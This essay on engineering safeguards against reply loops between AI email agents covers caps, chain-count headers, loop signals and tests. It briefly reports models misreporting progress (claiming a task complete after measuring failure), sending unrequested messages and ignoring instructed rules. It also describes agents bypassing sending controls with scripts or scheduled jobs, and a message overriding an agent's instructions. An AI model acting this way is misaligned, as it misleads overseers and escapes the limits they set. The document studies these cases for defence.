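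The second step prevents duplicate answers. A vacation program only needs to record senders, but an agent may have good reason to answer Carla three times in a day, so it has to record individual messages. Nylas may deliver one notification up to five times if the receiving program is slow to acknowledge it, and two copies of the program may process it at the same moment. To avoid answering twice, each copy first tries to store the message ID, using a single database operation that succeeds only if the ID isn't there yet. The copy that succeeds answers the message, and any other copy stops.

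Nylas suggests keeping each ID for 24 to 48 hours, which is long enough to catch repeated notifications. An agent that periodically rereads its mailbox should keep each ID for as long as the message stays there.

The sample code also locks a thread while the agent composes a reply. The lock expires after 30 seconds, which may be before the model has finished writing. And if Carla sends a correction while the thread is locked, the code records her message as handled and then skips it, so the agent never answers it. Making the correction wait until the lock is released would solve this second problem.

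If an agent records each reply before sending it, a crash loses one reply rather than causing a flood, as with a vacation program. Losing a meeting confirmation matters more than losing a vacation notice. The code can store "started" before the model writes and "sent" after the reply goes out, and show Ana any message that stays at "started".

The third step uses the same header checks as a vacation program. Cloudflare's *Email Handling*, documentation for building agents on the company's network, describes a ready-made function that recognises automatic replies from their headers.

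*Auto-reply detection* (Algor and Belyea, 2026) reports that header checks missed unlabelled out-of-office replies sent to the AI agents of Ada, a company whose agents answer customers' emails. The resulting loops ran to thousands of turns and were hard to detect and end. Ada then had its model also read the emails' text to identify automatic messages, and the system now finds about 8,000 a week.

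Algor and Belyea considered putting a separate classifier in front of the model. It would have run on every message, but checked each one without the rest of the conversation. They instead built the detection into the model's main step, which can use the whole conversation and needs no extra model call, but the model isn't guaranteed to use it. Ana's agent can have both a check that always runs and one that uses the conversation, by checking the headers of every message and having the model assess those that pass.

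### Labels and the chain count

The agent should label its replies "auto-replied" and the first message of any conversation it starts "auto-generated". But Ben's vacation notice is also labelled "auto-replied", so Ana's agent needs another way to recognise mail from an agent it may answer.

Moore's standard allows for this. Programs can add experimental parameters to the label if the names begin with "x-", for use "among consenting parties". A responder that doesn't know the parameter must still recognise the label. Ana's and Ben's agents could agree on a name and send this:

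```
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied; x-chain=3
```

A vacation program does not answer a message labelled as an automatic reply. Ben's agent also reads a parameter in the message, which shows that this is the third message since a person last took part. Ana's agent answers mail labelled as automatic only if it has this parameter, the number is below a limit, and the sender is on a list of agents she has agreed to deal with. It ignores Ben's vacation notice because the notice has no number.

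Messages in an agreed exchange also need a real return path, such as the agent's own mailbox, because automatic responders must not answer a message with a null one. The agent can still use a null return path for one-off notices.

A message from a person sets the count to zero. Each automatic message is numbered one higher than the message it answers, and Ana's agent doesn't answer a message numbered 10 or above. Another program might drop the number, as could happen with Palme's counter, so the agent also keeps its own count for each thread and uses whichever number is higher. If it sends message 1 and gets an unlabelled, unnumbered answer, it counts the answer as 2 and sends 3.

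Deciding what counts as a message from a person is harder. Ana's code can detect when she wrote or approved a message herself, but an unlabelled message from Ben's address could come from Ben or from an agent that doesn't label its mail. If unlabelled messages reset the count, the counter would fail to stop loops with such agents. These messages should therefore add to the count unless Ana has confirmed that a person reads and writes the mail at that address. Some real people will then reach the limit, and Ana will have to allow those conversations to continue.

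Email already has a rough count of this kind, because a reply normally adds an entry to the References field. Cloudflare (2025) blocks programs on its platform from replying once that field has more than 100 entries. These programs may also reply only once to each incoming message, only to its sender, and only if the message passes DMARC, which checks that the domain in the From line authorised it.

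Ana's agent couldn't override this limit, since Cloudflare enforces it. But 100 is high, and the field also counts messages from people. Two agents that each take a minute to reply would need 100 minutes to reach it, and a program that replies with a fresh header would restart the count.

### Which cap stops which loop

Suppose Ana's agent may send up to 5 messages in a thread, 20 a day to any one recipient, and 200 a day overall. The code counts the messages the agent sends, by recipient.

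The thread cap should reset only when Ana steps in, not after a fixed time. Nylas's sample code allows three messages per thread in five minutes and then escalates to a person. That stops a fast loop, but if each round trip takes slightly more than 100 seconds, the loop would never reach the limit and the agent would send over 800 messages a day.

To see how the caps work, suppose the other agents have no limits, don't label their mail, don't pass on the count, and each take one minute to reply.

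In a simple loop, Ana's agent writes to Ben's, and the two keep replying in the same thread. After Ben's agent answers her agent's fifth message, the thread cap stops her agent from replying again, so the loop ends after 10 messages.

Now suppose Ben's agent opens a new thread for every answer, as a help desk might open a new ticket. Ana's agent sends only one message in each thread, so the thread cap never applies. The correspondent cap ends this loop after her agent's twentieth message and Ben's reply to it, for a total of 40 messages.

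Delegation can create a ring of three agents. Ana's agent asks Ben's for a meeting room, and Ben's agent asks Carla's, which manages the rooms. Carla's agent then asks Ana's how many people are coming. Ana's agent sends Ben's a revised request, and the ring starts again. If each message begins a new thread, the thread cap doesn't apply here either. A cap on replies to the sender would also fail, because no agent answers the one that wrote to it. A cap on messages to each recipient works, because every message from Ana's agent goes to Ben's. The ring stops after 60 messages, or after 15 if the agents stay in one thread.

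If Ben's system changes its address as well as the thread each time, only the overall cap is left.

| Loop | Cap that stops it | Sent by Ana's agent | Messages in all | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one thread | thread | 5 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Two agents, new thread each time | correspondent | 20 | 40 | 40 minutes |
| Ring of three, new thread each time | correspondent | 20 | 60 | 1 hour |
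| New thread and new address each time | overall | 200 | 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

If every agent passes on the chain count, all four loops end after 10 messages. Each message carries the count from the one before, so changing the thread or address doesn't reset it. Caps are still necessary for agents that don't pass it on.

Thread caps are also necessary when messages multiply. Suppose three agents answer every message they receive and copy the other two. The number of messages doubles at each step, so a chain limit of 10 would allow 1,023 messages, just as a hop limit allows many copies of a forwarded message. With a thread cap of 5 on each agent, the three could send only 15 in total.

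Rings also weaken limits that apply to pairs. OpenClaw counts messages between each pair of bots and intervenes when a pair exceeds 20 a minute. In a ring of three, each pair carries a third of the traffic, so the bots could exchange 60 messages a minute without exceeding the limit.

A separate check on recipients should run before the caps. In its guide to autonomous email agents, Nylas has the code check every recipient against a blocklist and then an allowlist. A message that fails this check isn't sent and doesn't count toward the quota.

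### What to do at a cap

When the agent reaches a cap, it should send nothing more and alert Ana. A closing message, such as "I'll leave it there, let me know if you need anything else", is another automatic message, and Ben's agent may reply with thanks. If the code lets the agent send a closing message whenever it is over the cap, the cap has no effect.

Language models tend to send such messages. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models report their progress correctly at different stages of a task. One test checked whether they stayed quiet after the task was over and no report was due. Most models sent another report anyway, in 90% to 100% of cases.

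The code should also mark the messages the agent didn't answer as held until Ana decides what to do. If they stay unread and the agent works through its unread mail the next morning, the daily caps will have reset and the loop will resume at 20 messages a day.

Ana needs only one alert per thread. It should give the number of messages, show the latest few and let her continue or stop the exchange. It should not go to a mailbox that the agent reads, or the agent may answer it. If a person was waiting at the other end, a prompt alert lets Ana write to them herself.

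Agents that run on the same software can safely receive more feedback. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes how copies of its programming agent, Claude Code, can write to each other. The receiving copy limits messages from each sender, drops identical ones that arrive close together and queues at most 50. If it drops a message from an interactive session on the same machine, the software tells the sending copy why and instructs it not to resend right away. Ana's agent can't count on a stranger's software to treat a refusal this way, and a refusal sent by email would be one more message to answer.

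### Why the limits belong in the sending code

An agent may not follow rules written into its instructions, such as "don't reply more than five times" or "label every message". In one experiment, Wang and colleagues told models to end every message to a simulated customer with a tag naming the current stage of the task. Of the eleven models they ran on the full set of telecom tasks, seven did this at least 93% of the time, and the other four did it at most about 10% of the time. If a chain count depended on one of those four, it would soon disappear. A few lines of code can instead add the count to every message as a header.

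A message can also override an agent's instructions. Shapira and colleagues started the relay between Ash and Flux with only a request from someone who didn't own either agent. Code that blocks sending also gives an agent a way to stay silent, which Ash lacked.

Hou and colleagues don't count a model's own decision to stop as a limit. They add that a cap on turns within one agent's task doesn't restrict an outer loop that keeps restarting the task. For email, the caps therefore need to apply at the point where messages leave, and the counts must persist from one run of the agent to the next.

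The sending code should run as a separate program that holds the mailbox password, and every message should pass through it. The agent must not be able to bypass this program. An agent that can run commands and read the password can write a script that sends mail directly, and a scheduled job could run that script long after the conversation ends.

The model can still stop early, for example if Ben's agent has already confirmed the time and no answer is needed, but it shouldn't be able to raise a cap.

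### Signs of a loop

Caps limit the damage from a loop, but Ana may want to catch one sooner. She can use four signals without knowing what the exchange costs.

The length of the unattended chain is the most direct sign of a loop, and the agent can measure it from its own records. An endless loop eventually passes any limit, so raising the limit from 10 to 20 messages delays detection by ten messages but doesn't cause Ana to miss the loop, provided her code can tell that the messages belong together.

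Reply speed is a less reliable clue. Six answers in a row that each arrive within a minute, at three in the morning, probably come from a program. But an agent that checks its mail every half hour, as OpenClaw's agents do by default, takes about as long to answer as a busy person. For such an agent, the regular timing of the replies is a better clue than their speed.

Software for single agents often detects loops by checking for repeated content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating three identical outputs as a sign that an agent is stuck. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. Its step limits were too coarse to catch this, so its developers added a check for repeated actions. The software first warns the agent. If the agent repeats the action, the software pauses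 and asks the user.

The check works well there because a repeated command is often identical to the last one, but emails between agents usually differ. The code can remove quoted text, dates and ticket numbers before comparing messages. That would catch most vacation notices and help desk replies, but it would miss two models that keep thanking each other in different words.

Progress on the task is the most informative signal, but the code has to measure it from outside the conversation. If the agents are scheduling a meeting, the code can check whether the calendar has a new entry or the list of possible times has become shorter. If neither has happened in six messages, the agents are probably stuck.

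Asking the model whether it is making progress is much less reliable. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model had to restore a phone's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 but reported the task complete. In the middle of tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the correct stage at most 11.5% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, always identified the stage correctly in the middle of a task, once some extra formatting was removed from its replies. After the task was complete, it was right only 48.1% of the time, and its wrong answers named an earlier stage. For a mail agent, this error matters more, because a model that mistakes a finished task for an unfinished one may send another message.

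### Missed loops and false alarms

The signals produce different errors. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 threads a month, of which 20 are loops. The figures below are invented to show how the two kinds of error compare.

| Signal | Loops caught | Loops missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 unattended messages | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |
| Six replies in a row within a minute each | 14 | 6 | 50 | 22% |
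| Same text three times | 8 | 12 | 5 | 62% |
| Six messages with no change in the task | 17 | 3 | 20 | 46% |

Because loops are rare, even a signal that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary threads produces mostly false alarms. How much harm these do depends on how the system responds. If it pauses one thread and Ana needs a minute to check it, 100 false alarms take her less than two hours a month. If it blocks the correspondent until an administrator intervenes, the same 100 alarms could do more harm than the loops.

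A sensible system pauses a thread whenever the chain is too long and uses the other signals to pause it sooner. Three identical messages would justify stopping at once, since that signal is rarely wrong. Fast replies alone would not, but fast replies without any change in the calendar might. If Ana gets too many false alarms, she can raise the chain limit. Suppose a limit of 20 cuts them from 100 to 10. The 19 loops it catches would each run for ten more messages, adding 190 messages a month, which is a good trade for 90 fewer false alarms.

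Spending limits are a useful backstop, but they take effect late. The relay that Shapira and colleagues set up used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 30 cents at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. A $100 limit would allow more than 300 times as much traffic before stopping it. The limit would also stop everything else the agent does.

Another danger of relying on spending limits, according to *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), is that an agent may take several consequential actions before anyone notices. A mail agent could book a dozen rooms for less than a dollar in computing costs. The paper recommends human approval for anything that can't be undone.

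### Objections

Other agents can leave out labels or forge them. The agent that wrote to Schneier ran its own mail server, so it could have put anything in its headers. The caps therefore apply to all mail Ana's agent answers, labeled or not. Putting a false "x-chain=1" on every message doesn't help a careless or hostile agent much either, since Ana's agent uses its own count if that is higher.

A sender could also forge a high number in Carla's name to silence Ana's agent. To limit the harm, the agent should trust a number only if the message passes DMARC, and otherwise use its own count. Cloudflare's toolkit can sign the headers of outgoing mail so that the agent can check whether a reply belongs to a conversation it took part in. The signature is valid for 30 days by default. Ana's agent could use the same technique to put a signed count in its own message ID, which correctly formatted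 replies copy into their In-Reply-To field.

An agent that can open accounts freely can avoid any limit per correspondent by writing from new addresses. Schneier's correspondent claimed that identity checks had not blocked it once in twenty hours. The overall cap of 200 messages a day still holds, but a hostile sender could use it up and leave Ana's agent unable to answer anybody. Reserving 100 of those messages for known correspondents would prevent that.

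None of the caps restricts incoming mail. Shapira and colleagues disabled an agent's mail server with about ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. The mail server needs its own limits on size and storage.

Another objection is that the count restarts when a conversation moves. If Ana's agent also uses Slack and Telegram, and each connection has its own cap of 20 messages a day, Ben's agent can draw 60 messages from it. OpenClaw partly prevents this on Telegram, where groups can be divided into topics. It applies one limit to a pair of bots across all the topics in a group, so changing topics doesn't reset the count. But it counts each chat separately, so a pair that moves to another group gets a new allowance.

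Ana's code can keep one set of counts for all her agent's channels and store it on disk so that a restart doesn't erase it. But it may treat an email address and a Slack account as two agents when they belong to one. The overall cap works either way, so it's worth having even if the other caps seem sufficient.

The most serious objection to caps is that they interrupt useful work. A contract negotiation could easily need more than five messages from each side. Ana then gets an alert, sees that the agents are making progress and allows five more. This takes her only a minute, but if it happens twenty times a day, she will probably start approving without looking, and the cap will no longer protect her.

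Agents can avoid many of these interruptions by putting more into each message. If Ana's agent lists all her free times at once, Ben's agent can choose one and hers can confirm it, which takes three messages in total. Claude Code encourages this by refusing further messages when a session sends too many in a short time, and telling Claude to combine the rest or wait. A session can also ask another session on the same machine for a single notice when that session finishes its work, instead of asking repeatedly.

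For longer tasks, Ana can set a higher cap for a particular correspondent. Past conversations are the best guide. If 99 out of 100 contract negotiations finish within 12 messages from her agent, a thread cap of 12 will rarely interrupt one. She shouldn't remove the cap even for a trusted correspondent, because well-meaning agents can loop as easily as careless ones.

### An acceptance test

Before the agent gets a real mailbox, Ana can test it with addresses she controls. She should run each test twice, once with the real model and once with a simple script in its place that answers every message and always ends with a question. The script is needed because a well-behaved model may stop replying on its own, which would hide a broken cap.

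| The agent's partner | What to do | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A vacation notice | Have the agent write to an address with a correctly labelled notice | it doesn't answer the notice |
| A careless vacation program | Repeat with no label and an ordinary return path | it sends at most 5 messages, and Ana gets one alert |
| A bounce | Have the agent write to an address that doesn't exist | it doesn't answer the bounce or keep trying the address |
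| A copy of itself | Let the two agents discuss a meeting | they exchange at most 10 messages |
| A copy that hides the chain | Remove the labels and counts, and start a new thread for every message | they exchange at most 40 messages |
| A mailing list | Subscribe the agent, its copy and a vacation program, then post a message | neither agent posts to the list |

The tests should run for at least two days, because a loop that stops at a daily cap may start again when the cap resets, and a scheduled job may not run until the next morning. Ana should also restart the agent halfway through the test with its copy, to check that it keeps its counts.

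To test for duplicate replies, Nylas recommends delivering the same notification to several copies of the program at once, because a test with a single copy won't show whether the lock works. The agent passes if it sends exactly one reply.

Ana should repeat the tests whenever she changes the model, its instructions or the mail software. Ada can retest its detector on a collection of anonymised conversations, each with an expected result. Ana can build a similar collection by adding every real loop and false alarm her agent runs into.
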